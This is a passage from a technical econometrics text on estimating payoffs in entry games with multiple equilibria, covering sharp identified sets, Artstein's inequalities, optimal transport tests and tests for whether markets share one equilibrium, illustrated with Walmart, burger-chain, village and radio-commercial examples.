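Koh tested the method on Walmart's and Kmart's entry into 2,065 US counties. Computing the ranges of nine parameters took 112 seconds. Approximating the sharp set took 14,061 seconds, even though Koh had already used the fast method to narrow the search. The extra restrictions mattered for the main question, the effect of competition. In units of the standard deviation of the unobserved terms, that effect was between −0.95 and 0 with the fast method, and between −0.86 and −0.10 with the slow one.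 The fast method's upper limit is 0 only because Koh assumed that competition can't help, so the fast method by itself doesn't show that the two chains hurt each other.

The second test used 55,158 urban census tracts. In each tract, McDonald's, Burger King and Wendy's each had no outlet, one, or at least two, so there were 27 possible outcomes. The model had 18 parameters, and the calculation took 79 minutes on six processors. Every chain's outlets reduced the profits of both rivals. The effects were between 0.07 and 0.61 standard deviations, and their ranges overlapped too much to show which rival reduces a chain's profits most.

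### Empty and suspiciously narrow sets

If no payoffs satisfy all the inequalities, either the sample is misleading or an assumption is wrong. In the ATM study, Pakes and colleagues added inequalities that weight banks by market population, the number of banks in the market, and their own number of branches. No cost satisfied all of the inequalities. The cost that came closest was about $20,000, below the original lower bound, and a specification test rejected the model. One possible reason is that banks with many branches have systematically cheaper or more expensive ATMs, which would violate the assumption behind the added weights.

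An empty set can also arise by chance in a correct model. The lower end of an estimated range is the highest of several noisy lower bounds, so it tends to be too high. Likewise, the upper end tends to be too low. Adding inequalities therefore tends to make the estimated range too narrow.

A narrow set can be more misleading than an empty one because it looks like a precise result. Suppose that in the entry example firm 1 had been alone in 1,400 markets and firm 2 in 800, with the other two frequencies unchanged. Only d_1 = 0 and d_2 = −0.75 would then fit the data, and a researcher would conclude that firm 2's presence doesn't hurt firm 1.

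But the same data could arise if being alone in a market were worth slightly more to firm 1 than the model assumes (0.1 on average) and slightly less to firm 2 (−0.11). Both effects could then be −0.48, with firm 1 winning nearly every contested market. Because of a small error in the assumed distribution, the model gives a single wrong answer instead of a range of possible effects. If firm 1 had been alone in 1,500 markets and firm 2 in 700, no pair of negative effects would have fit the data, and the error would have been obvious.

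Some methods can't produce an empty region. Ciliberto and Tamer compare each candidate with the best-fitting one, so the best-fitting one always stays in. They also note that the distance function almost always has a single lowest point, even when the payoffs are only partially identified. A nonempty region is therefore no evidence that the model fits, and readers have to look at the smallest distance, which was far from zero in every version of the airline model. Part of that distance is probably noise, since few markets share the same combination of characteristics, but the published figures don't show how much.

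Molinari points out that outer sets are also less likely to reveal a wrong assumption, because they don't use everything that the data and assumptions imply. The fast method can thus return a reasonable-looking range for a model that the full set of inequalities would reject.

Ranges that end at the edge of the values searched are also suspect. Canay and colleagues' interval for Energy Brands' costs starts at −$40,000, the lowest value they tried, so the data provide no lower bound. In Koh's study of burger chains, the accepted values for the importance of shared local conditions reach the top of the grid and imply a correlation of at least 0.96 between the chains' unobserved profits. Koh considers this plausible, since a place that suits one burger chain usually suits the others. The high correlation could also mean that the model's two observed characteristics, the number of restaurants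 nearby and the chain's own outlets in the county, leave out much of what makes a location attractive.

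## Getting the tightest bounds the model allows

The airline study bounded the probability of each outcome separately. Such bounds can allow payoffs that couldn't have produced the data under any selection rule. Suppose a researcher studies how villages get their food but can't see where each village is. Under the payoffs the researcher is testing, half the villages are near a forest, where hunting stags and hunting hares are both equilibria. The other half are on a lake, where the equilibria are fishing with nets and fishing with lines. In the data, half the villages hunt stags, half hunt hares, and none fish.

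Each of the four outcomes is an equilibrium in half of the villages and is never the only one, so its frequency can be anything from 0 to 50%. The data satisfy all of these bounds. But the lakeside villages have to fish one way or the other, so exactly half of all villages should hunt. The single-outcome bounds miss this because they count the same forest villages toward both the maximum for stags and the maximum for hares.

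### Bounds on groups of outcomes

The remedy is to check groups of outcomes as well as single ones. For every set K of outcomes,

P(the outcome is in K) ≤ Pr(at least one equilibrium is in K)

The left side of each inequality is a frequency in the data, and the right side follows from the candidate payoffs and the assumed distribution of the unobserved terms. Econometricians call these Artstein's inequalities. A 1983 theorem by Zvi Artstein implies that if all of them hold, some selection rule reproduces the data exactly, so the payoffs that satisfy them all make up the sharp identified set. The researcher therefore doesn't have to search through selection rules, which would be infeasible because a rule can depend on the unobserved terms in any way.

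For the group "stags or hares", the left side is 100% and the right side is 50%, so the candidate payoffs violate the inequality. Lower bounds need no separate inequalities. For example, the inequality for the group of all outcomes except stags limits how often villages do something other than hunt stags, which gives a lower bound on how often they do hunt them.

The set of equilibria is a random set because it varies from market to market with the unobserved circumstances. The right side of the inequality, as a function of K, is a Choquet capacity, which resembles a probability but need not be additive. In the villages, the capacity is 50% for stags, 50% for hares, and also 50% for the two together. In the entry example with effects of −0.5, the capacities of the four outcomes add up to 1.0625, the same total that ruled out maximum likelihood.

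Galichon and Henry (2011), in *Set identification in models with multiple equilibria*, describe the sharp set as the payoffs for which the observed frequencies lie in the "core" of this capacity. The term comes from cooperative game theory, where the core is the set of divisions of a total that no coalition could improve on.

As Molinari notes, the simple bounds are already sharp in the two-firm entry game with pure strategies. This is because, when no market has equilibria in both of two groups of outcomes, the capacity of the combined group is the sum of the separate capacities, so its inequality follows from the separate ones and the researcher can skip it. In the entry game, "only firm 1" and "only firm 2" are the only two outcomes that can both be equilibria of the same market. That leaves five inequalities, for neither firm, both firms, only firm 1, only firm 2, and exactly one entrant.

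The frequencies of no entrant, one entrant and two entrants add up to 1, as do their capacities, so these three inequalities must hold as equalities. The lower bound for "only firm 1" is therefore the share of markets with one entrant minus the upper bound for "only firm 2". Bounding each outcome from above and below thus uses everything the model implies. With more firms or actions, equilibria can overlap in more complicated ways, and the simple bounds generally give only an outer set.

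### Sending markets to outcomes

Galichon and Henry also turn the test into a transport problem. The model predicts how many markets have each combination of equilibria, and the data show how many have each outcome. The researcher tries to send every market to an observed outcome that is one of its equilibria. For the entry example with effects of −0.5, this works:

| Equilibria of the market | Neither | Only firm 1 | Only firm 2 | Both | Markets predicted |
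|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 800 | | | | 800 |
| Only firm 1 | | 1,000 | | | 1,000 |
| Only firm 2 | | | 1,000 | | 1,000 |
| Only firm 1 *or* only firm 2 | | 100 | 100 | | 200 |
| Both | | | | 200 | 200 |
| **Markets observed** | 800 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 200 | 3,200 |

All 3,200 markets can be matched to observed outcomes, so these effects are in the identified set. The fourth row also shows that splitting the contested markets evenly is a selection rule that fits. The 100 villages can't all be matched this way. The 50 forest villages can be matched to stags or hares, but the 50 lakeside villages can be matched only to fishing, and the data contain no fishing villages.

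This is a problem of optimal transport, the branch of mathematics that grew out of Gaspard Monge's 1781 question of how to move piles of earth at the lowest cost. Here, matching a market to one of its own equilibria has a cost of 0, and matching it to any other outcome has a cost of 1. Payoffs belong to the identified set if and only if the minimum total cost is 0.

Galichon and Henry (2026), in *An Econometrician's Guide to Optimal Transport*, explain the duality theorem that connects this test to the inequalities. The cost of the cheapest plan equals the most a haulier could earn by charging separately for loading and unloading, if the two charges can never add up to more than the cost of the trip. When costs are 0 or 1, that maximum is the largest violation of Artstein's inequalities. In the villages, the cost of the cheapest plan and the largest violation are both 50%.

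The researcher simulates markets as in the airline study, but counts how often each combination of equilibria comes up. A standard program for finding the maximum flow through a network then checks whether the candidate payoffs are consistent with the observed outcomes, separately for each combination of observed characteristics. Galichon and Henry's 2011 illustration, with up to two firms of each of two types, had 9 outcomes and 14 combinations of equilibria. They could test about 100,000 candidate payoffs in under a second on a laptop. A more general algorithm, which searches directly for the most violated inequality, tested about 1,000 a second.

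### When players randomize

The flow test requires every observed outcome to be an equilibrium. But if the firms in a contested market play the mixed equilibrium, the researcher sees one draw from it, and in that draw both firms may have entered, which is not an equilibrium.

*Sharp Identification Regions in Models with Convex Moment Predictions* (Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari, 2011) treats each equilibrium as a list of outcome probabilities. A pure equilibrium gives one outcome a probability of 1. For given payoffs, the paper averages these lists over the unobserved circumstances under every possible rule for selecting among equilibria. The averages form a convex set, called the Aumann expectation of the random set of equilibrium outcome probabilities. The payoffs belong to the identified set if and only if the observed outcome frequencies lie inside this convex set.

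To check this without computing the whole set, suppose that someone pays a prize of w_k for every market with outcome k (a negative prize is a fine). However the players select equilibria, the average prize can't be higher than if they always selected the equilibrium with the highest expected prize:

Σ w_k × P(k) ≤ average over markets of [ the highest Σ w_k × σ(k) among the market's equilibria σ ]

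where σ(k) is the probability that equilibrium σ produces outcome k. The payoffs are in the identified set if this holds for every list of prizes. There are infinitely many such lists, but finding the one with the largest violation is a concave maximization problem, which standard software solves reliably.

Artstein's inequalities correspond to a prize of 1 for the outcomes in K and 0 for the rest. These prizes are enough for pure strategies but not for mixed ones, as the entry game shows. Suppose the effects are −0.5 and that, of 3,200 markets, 800 have no firm, 240 have both, and each firm is alone in 1,080. The inequality holds for all 14 groups of outcomes, yet no selection rule can produce these data. Pure equilibria put both firms in only 200 markets, so the other 40 must come from mixed play in contested markets. In 800 markets, both firms would lose money even alone, so those markets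 are always empty. Mixed play would also leave some contested markets empty, which would bring the total above the 800 observed.

The contradiction appears when we add 1 for each market with both firms and subtract 1 for each empty market. The total is −560 in the data, but no selection rule could bring it above about −567.

According to a theorem in Galichon and Henry's 2011 paper, groups of outcomes suffice whenever a game has at most one properly mixed equilibrium alongside its pure ones. This example meets that condition and contradicts the theorem. The paper's general procedure for mixed strategies is unaffected because it searches over all prizes, as does the method of Beresteanu and colleagues.

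In the original entry data, allowing mixed strategies doesn't change the identified set, because having exactly 800 empty markets rules out mixed play.

Beresteanu and colleagues' approach also covers games with private information and weaker solution concepts such as correlated equilibrium. Its main drawback is that the researcher must find every equilibrium, including mixed ones, for each draw of the unobserved terms. This quickly gets harder with more players and actions, and Beresteanu and colleagues acknowledge that it limits the method to games with few players.

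### Cutting the number of inequalities

With n outcomes there are 2^n − 2 groups to check, which is 14 for the two-firm game, about 134 million for the 27 outcomes in Koh's study of burger chains, and about 1.8 × 10^19 for the 64 outcomes in the airline study. A flow program doesn't have to list them, but it returns only the size of the largest violation. In a finite sample, the researcher also has to know whether chance could explain that violation, and the usual confidence regions require a standard error for every inequality.

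Many of the inequalities are redundant. Galichon and Henry call a collection of groups of outcomes core-determining if its inequalities imply all the others. They prove that a small collection is enough when the outcomes can be ordered so that each market's equilibria are consecutive, and the markets can be ordered so that neither the lowest nor the highest equilibrium moves down from one market to the next. The researcher then has to check only the cumulative shares, meaning the share of markets with outcomes at or below each point in the order, which takes 2n − 2 inequalities for n outcomes.

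The villages meet this condition when the outcomes are ordered stags, hares, nets, lines. The forest villages' equilibria are the first two outcomes and the lakeside villages' are the last two, so the cumulative share up to hares must be exactly 50%, and six inequalities replace 14. In the game with two types of firm, one outcome does not fit the pattern. After checking that outcome separately and removing it, Galichon and Henry need 14 inequalities instead of 510.

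Not every game has such an order. Luo and Wang (2017) and Luo and colleagues (2024) studied core-determining classes further. But Li and Henry (2026), in *Indirect Inference in Incomplete and Partially Identified Econometric Models*, report that the reduced list is often still too long for existing inference methods. Practitioners then commonly pick a manageable subset of inequalities, and it is hard to tell how much sharpness they lose.

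### How much narrower the sharp bounds are

Beresteanu and colleagues measured the gain from using the sharp set in 360 versions of the two-firm entry game with mixed strategies, made by combining 36 pairs of competition effects with 10 selection rules. For each version, they compared the sharp set with the set that satisfies Ciliberto and Tamer's upper and lower bounds on the probabilities of single outcomes, extended to mixed strategies. The total length of the ranges for the two competition effects was 20% to 97% shorter under the sharp set, and the reduction was below 25% in only 6% of the versions.

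These gains are large, but the design favors the sharp bounds. In all 360 versions, the firms play the mixed equilibrium in at least a quarter of the contested markets. If they played only pure equilibria and the researcher knew it, there would be no gain in this game.

Galichon and Henry's comparison, for the game with two types of firm, involves only pure strategies. In their data, 10% of markets are empty. They report that the sharp set contains a single pair of values for two of the competition effects, −0.25 and −0.4, while the set from bounding each outcome separately is much larger. But they used only upper bounds for the separate outcomes. When an empty market is an equilibrium, it is the only one, so the lower bound on its probability equals the upper bound. Adding that lower bound shrinks the larger set to a short curve. Every point on the curve reproduces the data exactly, including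 the pair −0.24 and −0.417, so the sharp set must be the curve too. A search over a grid of values could easily have found only one point on it. For these two effects, bounding each outcome from both sides is as tight as using the sharp bounds.

Galichon and Henry also found that, for many possible frequencies in this game, some payoffs satisfy the single-outcome upper bounds but none satisfy all of Artstein's inequalities. In those cases, the single-outcome bounds alone would fail to reject a wrong model.

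Their application to real data concerns 948 American families with two children and an elderly parent. Each child decides whether to take part in choosing the parent's care, and the survey records which child, if either, became the main caregiver. The payoffs are in units of the standard deviation of the children's unobserved benefit from taking part. According to the 95% confidence region:

- The family values care by a child more if the parent is disabled, by 1.98 to 7.30.
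- It values that care less if the caregiver lives more than an hour away, by 1.31 to 2.98.
- It values care by a firstborn daughter more than care by a firstborn son, by 0.41 to 2.41.

Engers and Stern had already found the effect of daughters in a version of the model that ruled out multiple equilibria, and the effect still appears without that assumption. Computing the region took a few hours on a laptop. Galichon and Henry allowed for mixed strategies here but checked the inequalities only for groups of outcomes. As argued above, the region may therefore be wider than necessary, but it is still valid because payoffs that fit the data always satisfy these inequalities.

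### Methods from 2026

The methods so far require the researcher to derive the model's random set or its inequalities before testing any payoffs. *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference in Models* (Botosaru, Loh and Muris, 2026) removes that step. It treats the unobserved terms as inputs to the model and, for an entry game, adds another input that selects the equilibrium. The test is a contest between two imaginary opponents. One gives each outcome a score between 0 and 1 to try to make the average score in the data higher than the model can reach. The other picks the joint distribution of the inputs, within the assumptions, that brings the model's average closest to the data's. If the first opponent can't create a gap between the two averages, the payoffs fit the data, at least to an arbitrarily close approximation. In the villages, scoring both kinds of hunting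 1 and both kinds of fishing 0 gives a gap of 0.5.

With finitely many outcomes, linear programs compute this gap exactly or bracket it between two certified numbers. A bootstrap procedure then gives confidence regions. In an appendix, Botosaru and colleagues apply the method to a two-firm entry game with normally distributed unobserved terms and no observed characteristics, and obtain the same identified set as Beresteanu and colleagues.

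The new method is more flexible about assumptions. A researcher could require that the two firms split the contested markets evenly, or describe the unobserved terms by a few averages instead of a full distribution. The method can impose any restriction that is linear in the distribution of the inputs, whereas the convexity argument of Beresteanu and colleagues can fail when the researcher restricts the selection rule. However, the method requires a global search over the values of the unobserved terms, which can be slow. Any bracket it returns is correct, but the bracket is not guaranteed to become narrow enough to decide every case.

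A game with 100 potential entrants has about 1.3 × 10^30 outcomes, far too many to check one by one. Li and Henry give up sharpness to handle such games. They first summarize the data with an auxiliary model, which can be as simple as a few regressions of entry on firms' characteristics and needn't be correct. They then check whether the entry model, with the candidate payoffs and some selection rule, could generate data with the same regression coefficients, and they reject the payoffs if no selection rule comes close enough. Econometricians had long used this technique, indirect inference, for models that predict a single outcome. Li and Henry extend it to incomplete models using random-set theory, which reduces the search over selection rules to a concave maximization with only a few variables.

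In a simulation with 100 potential entrants and a sample of 5,000, testing one candidate took one to three seconds on a single processor thread, including 500 resampling draws to find the cutoff. Testing 10,000 candidates one after another would take three to eight hours.

The test uses only the features of the data that the regressions capture, so its precision depends on choosing the regressions well. When Li and Henry added rivals' characteristics to the regressions, the confidence intervals for the competition effects became substantially shorter. The method also assumes that the entry model is correct, including its family of distributions for the unobserved terms. Kaido and Molinari (2026) developed a related approach for incomplete models that may be wrong.

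## Testing whether the data come from one equilibrium

The bounds in the last two sections require no assumption about how players choose among equilibria, but they can be wide and slow to compute. When players have private information, researchers can use a much quicker method if they assume that players in all markets with the same observed characteristics play the same equilibrium. This single-equilibrium assumption allows the game to have other equilibria, as long as none of them appears in the data.

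### Estimating payoffs in two steps

Suppose two shops on a street each decide whether to open on Sunday. Using numbers from an example in de Paula's survey, a shop that opens alone loses 3.5 on average, and it gains 10.5 if the other shop opens too. Each shop also has a private shock to its payoff, such as that week's staff costs. The shocks are independent and follow the logistic distribution.

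Neither shop knows what the other will do, so each acts on the probability that the other opens. If a is the payoff from opening alone, d the interaction effect and p_i the probability that shop i opens, then

ln(p_1 / (1 − p_1)) = a + d × p_2

and the same holds with the shops swapped. In equilibrium both equations hold at once. With a = −3.5 and d = 10.5 there are three solutions, in which each shop opens with probability 0.047, 0.20 or 0.999. If each shop expects the other to stay closed, both usually do, and if each expects the other to open, both almost always do.

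A researcher can estimate a and d from these equations without computing an equilibrium. The first step is to estimate p_1 and p_2 by counting how often each shop opens. Because beliefs are correct in equilibrium, these frequencies also estimate what the shops expect of each other. The second step is to find the a and d that make each shop's behavior a best response to the other's. If shops with no neighbor open on 2.93% of Sundays, a must be −3.5. If the shops on every two-shop street play the low equilibrium, each opens on 4.73% of Sundays, so −3.003 = −3.5 + 0.0473 × d, and d is 10.5.

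Usually the data include no lone shops from which to estimate a, so the researcher needs an exclusion restriction, such as a tax rebate that only the rival can claim. Bajari, Hong, Krainer and Nekipelov proposed this estimator for static games in 2010 and used it to study peer effects in financial analysts' stock recommendations.

In dynamic games, firms' current decisions also affect future market conditions. Economists usually assume a Markov perfect equilibrium, in which strategies depend only on the current conditions that matter for payoffs. Computing one can take a long time, and a conventional estimator would have to repeat the computation for every candidate payoff. Aguirregabiria and Mira, and separately Bajari, Benkard and Levin, published two-step methods in 2007 that avoid this. They estimate the firms' choice probabilities and the way market conditions evolve directly from the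 data, then look for payoffs that make those choices optimal. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (Aguirregabiria, Collard-Wexler and Ryan, 2021) says such methods allow economists to estimate much more complex games than they can usually solve.

### What pooling two equilibria does

Few markets have long records, so researchers pool data across markets in the first step of estimation. Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016), in *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*, list more than a dozen empirical studies that assume, explicitly or implicitly, that all their markets play the same equilibrium.

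To see what happens when this is wrong, suppose that half of 1,000 streets play the low equilibrium and half the high one.

| Shops open | Low streets | High streets | All streets | If all played one equilibrium with the same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 499 | 500 | 274 |
| One | 45 | 1 | 46 | 499 |
| Neither | 454 | 0 | 454 | 227 |

The pooled probability that a shop opens is 0.523. With a known to be −3.5, the second step gives

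d = (ln(0.523/0.477) + 3.5) / 0.523 = 6.9

instead of 10.5. The average opening rate gives no warning, because 0.523 is an exact equilibrium of the game with an effect of 6.9. But no street in the data behaves that way. The error can also go in the other direction. If half the streets played the low equilibrium and half the middle one, the inferred effect would be about 12.

Pooling observations can cause problems even if only one equilibrium occurs at each value of the observed characteristics. Aguirregabiria and Mira (2019), in *Identification of games of incomplete information with multiple equilibria and unobserved heterogeneity*, describe a classroom where students are more willing to work hard if their classmates do, and the teacher's effort is measured from 0 to 1. When teacher effort is 0.52, the share of students who work hard can be about 5%, 52% or 94% in equilibrium. Below 0.48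 and above 0.61 there is only one equilibrium. When a characteristic is continuous, researchers normally estimate choice probabilities by averaging over similar observations. If classes just below 0.52 play the high equilibrium and classes just above it play the low one, the average will not match the choice probabilities of either group.

### A test based on correlation

The table also shows how to detect multiple equilibria. If the shops on every street played the same equilibrium, their decisions would be independent, and we would expect 274 streets with both shops open instead of 500. De Paula and Tang (2012) prove a general version of this result in *Inference of Signs of Interaction Effects in Simultaneous Games With Incomplete Information*. If private shocks are independent, players' actions are correlated across markets only if the data contain several equilibria. Any such correlation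 has the same sign as the interaction effect.

Suppose two players act with probabilities p_1 and p_2 in a given equilibrium. Independent shocks make their decisions independent within that equilibrium, so both act with probability p_1 × p_2. Across all markets, the covariance of the two decisions therefore equals the covariance of p_1 and p_2. If players in every market play the same equilibrium, these probabilities don't vary and the covariance is zero.

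Now suppose that the markets play several equilibria. Draw two markets at random, and call their choice probabilities p and q. The covariance is half the average value of

(p_1 − q_1) × (p_2 − q_2)

In player 1's equation, p_1 rises with p_2 if the interaction effect is positive and falls if it is negative. So when the two markets are in different equilibria, the product has the same sign as that effect. It can't be zero, because two equilibria with the same p_2 would also have the same p_1. The same argument for player 2 shows that the covariance also has the sign of player 2's effect, so a two-player game of this kind can have several equilibria only if both effects have the same sign.

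Two streets drawn at random from the 1,000 are in different equilibria half the time, and the product is then (0.999 − 0.047)² = 0.906. Averaging over all pairs and halving gives 0.23. Counting streets also gives 0.500 − 0.523² = 0.23.

The theorem doesn't assume a logistic distribution or any formula for payoffs, and it doesn't require knowing how many equilibria there are. It gives the sign of the interaction effect but not its size. If there is no correlation in the data, the sign remains unknown, and the test can miss multiple equilibria in a small sample. If half the streets were in the low equilibrium and half in the middle one, the correlation would be only about 0.06, and an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 2,500 streets. A researcher who runs the two-step estimator only after the data pass this test should allow for the chance that the test missed multiple equilibria.

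In a working paper with the same title, de Paula and Tang (2011) show that with three or more players, some may behave identically in every equilibrium. In their example, each of three firms loses 1 for every rival that acts. In one equilibrium firm 2 acts 78% of the time and firm 3 acts 1% of the time, and in another these rates are swapped. Firm 1 expects the same number of rivals to act in both equilibria, so it acts 6% of the time in each. The two-step estimator is still valid for firm 1, so it is useful to know which players behave differently across equilibria. De Paula and Tang therefore test whether each player's action is correlated with the number of others who act, and correct for running several tests at once.

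They apply the test to the timing of commercial breaks on American radio, using Andrew Sweeting's data for 59 days in 2001. Stations may want to air commercials at the same time, so that listeners who change stations find more commercials. For the three largest stations in each market, they find several equilibria and a positive interaction effect between 4 and 6 p.m., when many people are driving. They find no evidence of several equilibria between noon and 1 p.m. or between 9 and 10 p.m. When they also divide the markets by size, the afternoon evidence is clear for all three stations only in the smallest third of markets.

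### Conditions that players see and researchers don't

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that, given the observed characteristics, the only unobserved influences on payoffs are independent private shocks. Suppose that the shops don't affect each other at all, but half the streets are next to a Sunday flea market that the researcher doesn't know about. If opening is worth 7 near the market and −3 elsewhere, shops open with probability 0.999 near the market and 0.047 elsewhere. This produces the same frequencies as in the table's "All streets" column, so the test would wrongly indicate several equilibria and a positive interaction effect.

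Correlated private shocks have a similar effect, and so does complete information. In the earlier entry example, each firm responds to its rival's actual decision, so the two firms' decisions are correlated whether or not any market has multiple equilibria.

Liu, Vuong and Xu (2018), in *Rationalization and Identification of Binary Games with Correlated Types*, note that real data often contradict the independence of players' choices. They also prove that the standard model places no other restriction on the data if payoffs can take any form, the shocks are independent of one another and of the observed characteristics, and there is one equilibrium. A correlation therefore shows that some part of the model is wrong but not which part. Correlated shocks also invalidate the two-step estimator, because a player's own shock then contains information about the rival's, so players with different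 shocks expect different behavior from the rival.

### Separating hidden conditions from equilibria

Aguirregabiria and Mira give conditions under which a researcher can tell a hidden market condition, such as a flea market, from a second equilibrium. Their method first treats the data as a mixture of unlabeled market types, each a combination of a hidden condition and an equilibrium. Within a type, the players' actions are independent.

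With three shops on each street, the data contain seven independent frequencies, which matches the number of unknowns for two types of street (three opening probabilities for each type and the share of streets of one type). With two shops, there are only three frequencies for five unknowns. Aguirregabiria and Mira show that in games with two actions, the data can identify up to two types with three players and up to four with five. The types must also differ enough in behavior. With three players, every player must act differently in the two types, and this condition fails in the example where firm 1 never switches.

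Once the researcher knows the choice probabilities for each type of street, they can recover each type's payoffs using an exclusion restriction and a known distribution of private shocks. If both types have a = −3.5 and d = 10.5, they are in different equilibria of the same game. If one has a = −3, the other has a = 7, and d is zero in both, the two types have different payoffs and so are playing different games.

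Types are unlabeled, which makes them hard to match across towns. Suppose shop 2 pays a Sunday surcharge in some towns, and the researcher wants to see how shop 1 responds to the resulting change in shop 2's behavior. The researcher finds two types in towns with the surcharge and two in towns without it, but the data don't show which type in one group corresponds to which in the other, and a wrong match gives wrong payoffs. Aguirregabiria and Mira prove that the types can be matched if the hidden condition enters payoffs as a separate, additive term. The method can still mislead if there are more types than the number of players allows, or if the assumed shock distribution is wrong, since two equilibria of one game could then appear to have different payoffs.

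### Following markets over time

Repeated observations of the same markets show directly whether markets behave differently. After a year of Sundays, a shop on a low street would have opened two or three times and a shop on a high street nearly every week. Otsu and colleagues develop three tests for dynamic games, all of which ask whether a common process could have generated the data in every market:

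- The first compares each market's choice probabilities, or its probabilities of moving from one state to another, with those in the pooled data.
- The second compares the share of time that markets spend in each state in the long run. It usually has more power because it involves fewer quantities.
- The third is for short records. It asks whether the pooled model predicts how often markets reach each state from a given starting point.

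Unlike de Paula and Tang's theorem, these tests allow players' shocks to be correlated within a period. But Otsu and colleagues list three possible reasons for a rejection: the markets play different equilibria, they play different games, or the model omits some characteristic that differs between them. The flea market would lead to a rejection just as a second equilibrium would. The cause doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether pooling is safe. It does matter for the next step, because a better description of the markets could solve the third problem but not the first.

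Passing the tests doesn't guarantee that pooling is safe either. Two markets can spend the same share of time in each state even if firms enter and leave every year in one and every decade in the other. The first two tests also need long records, and the tests assume that behavior in each market follows the same rules over the whole period. If all markets moved from one equilibrium to another in the same year, comparing them might not reveal the change.

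Otsu and colleagues applied the tests to the data from Stephen Ryan's 2012 study of the US Portland cement industry, which pooled regional markets. The tests rejected the hypothesis that all the markets follow the same process. This casts doubt on the study's first-step estimates, but it isn't evidence that firms in different markets play different equilibria.

### Comparing players in different markets

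De Paula and Tang (2020), in *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types*, offer a test for cases where players in the same market have correlated private information, or see a condition that the researcher doesn't. The test compares the decision of a player in one market with that of the other player in a related market, such as the shop on the left side of one street and the shop on the right side of the next. The researcher must assume that related markets tend to play the same equilibrium but have independent shocks. If the data contain only one equilibrium, the two decisions are uncorrelated. If there are several and the game has two players, the correlation has the sign of the interaction effect, as before.

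The paper calculates the size of these correlations for a two-player game with an interaction effect of −2 and a correlation of 0.5 between the players' shocks. The covariance between players in paired markets is about −0.08 when two equilibria are equally common and about −0.03 when one of them occurs 10% of the time.

The test replaces one hard assumption with another. Neighboring streets may well share a habit of Sunday opening, but they may also share a flea market, which could produce the correlation without a second equilibrium. Pairing distant streets avoids this, but those streets' choices of equilibrium may be unrelated, and then the test will find nothing even if there are several equilibria. The 2011 radio study faced the same difficulty. In one version, it paired stations' decisions from different days in the same market, and the evidence for several equilibria in the late afternoon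 remained. This deals with events that affect all stations on one day, but it doesn't rule out lasting differences between markets, such as when local stations schedule the news.

For dynamic games, de Paula and Tang use the length of the record to separate the two explanations. They assume that each market stays in the same equilibrium, while the hidden condition can change from period to period. The number of paths the condition could have taken therefore grows with the length of the record, but the number of equilibria doesn't. The researcher can work out how many equilibria there are by counting how many distinct patterns the data must contain at different lengths.

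### When one equilibrium is plausible

The single-equilibrium assumption is most believable for one market observed over time, since players who have settled into a pattern have little reason to leave it. The researcher can then estimate choice probabilities separately for each market, which lets the equilibrium differ across markets and accounts for hidden conditions that don't change over time. It is safer to treat the periods before and after a major disruption, such as a new owner or a change in the law, as separate markets.

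The assumption that the data come from one equilibrium is also plausible for markets that share a culture. De Paula, citing George Mailath's work on how conventions evolve, argues that custom and past play can make one equilibrium the obvious choice for all players. A researcher might therefore pool streets within a region where Sunday opening has long been normal, but not with streets in a region where it is rare.

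Estimating each market separately requires a lot of data, though. After 500 Sundays on a single low street, the estimated probability that a shop opens could easily be 3.8% or 5.7% instead of 4.7%. If a is known to be −3.5 and the estimate is the same for both shops, the inferred interaction effect would be about 7 in the first case and about 12 in the second.

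## Using several equilibria to pin down payoffs

A second equilibrium in the data gives a researcher more information about payoffs if the researcher can separate it from the first. Pooling the two leads to the wrong payoffs, as the last section explained. When they are kept apart, the researcher can compare how players respond to the different behavior they face in each equilibrium, which shows how much they care about what others do.

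### Two equilibria, two equations

In the Sunday-opening example, a shop's log-odds of opening are a, its average payoff from opening alone, plus the neighbor's opening rate times d, its gain from an open neighbor. For the low equilibrium, this gives

−3.003 = a + 0.0473 × d

This is one equation with two unknowns. It holds if a is −3.5 and d is 10.5, but also if a is −3.003 and d is 0, in which case the shops ignore each other. On streets in the high equilibrium, each shop opens on 99.91% of Sundays, so

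6.990 = a + 0.9991 × d

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 9.993 = 0.9518 × d, so d is 10.5 and a is −3.5. The researcher needs neither lone shops nor a tax rebate. De Paula notes more generally that multiple equilibria can help identification because they add variation to the data.

The second equilibrium also makes the estimate much more precise. If a is known to be −3.5 and the data are 500 Sundays from one street in the low equilibrium, sampling error could easily move the inferred effect to about 7 or 12. With the high equilibrium as the second equation, the same errors move it only to 10.6 or 10.4. If the other streets were in the middle equilibrium, where shops open on 20.3% of Sundays, the estimates would be 11.3 and 9.8, because equilibria that are closer together are less informative.

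The method assumes that payoffs are the same on both kinds of street. If an unnoticed flea market explained the busy streets and the shops didn't affect each other, the two equations would still give an effect of 10.5. They have a solution for almost any pair of opening rates, so finding one is no evidence that the model is right. A third equilibrium would provide a test, because the log-odds on the middle streets would have to be −1.37.

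The researcher must also know which equilibrium each street is in, either from a long record of each street or by separating the two groups statistically, as in the last section.

### When radio stations play commercials

*The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials* (Sweeting, 2009) uses this idea to find out whether music stations want to run their commercials at the same time as their competitors. Advertisers would like them to, but a station might prefer a different time so that it is playing music when listeners switch away from rivals' commercials. Sweeting models the choice as a game with private information.

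A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the identification comes from. Stations choose between an early and a late slot in the hour. The late slot is worth b more than the early one, and overlapping with all rivals is worth d more than overlapping with none. If each rival picks the late slot with probability p, a station's log-odds of picking it are

b + d × (2p − 1)

Suppose that stations in every market pick the late slot 70% of the time. Then b + 0.4 × d = 0.85, which could hold because the late slot is better (a high b) or because stations choose it when others do (a high d). Now suppose that stations pick the late slot 70% of the time in half the markets and 30% of the time in the other half. The second half adds the equation b − 0.4 × d = −0.85, and the two equations together give b = 0 and d ≈ 2.1.

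Nationally, the two slots are equally popular, so two stations choosing independently would overlap half the time. Within these markets they overlap 58% of the time. This excess clustering, at different times in different markets, suggests that stations want to coordinate. A factor that makes one slot attractive everywhere, such as the way ratings are measured, can't explain this pattern.

Sweeting finds that stations do want to play commercials at the same time, so their interests are at least partly aligned with those of advertisers. But coordination is far from perfect, which is what a moderate incentive would produce in the simplified version. When b is 0, there are two clustering equilibria only if the incentive d is above 2 (in units of the scale of the private shocks). The stations split 60–40 when d is 2.03 and 90–10 when d is about 2.75.

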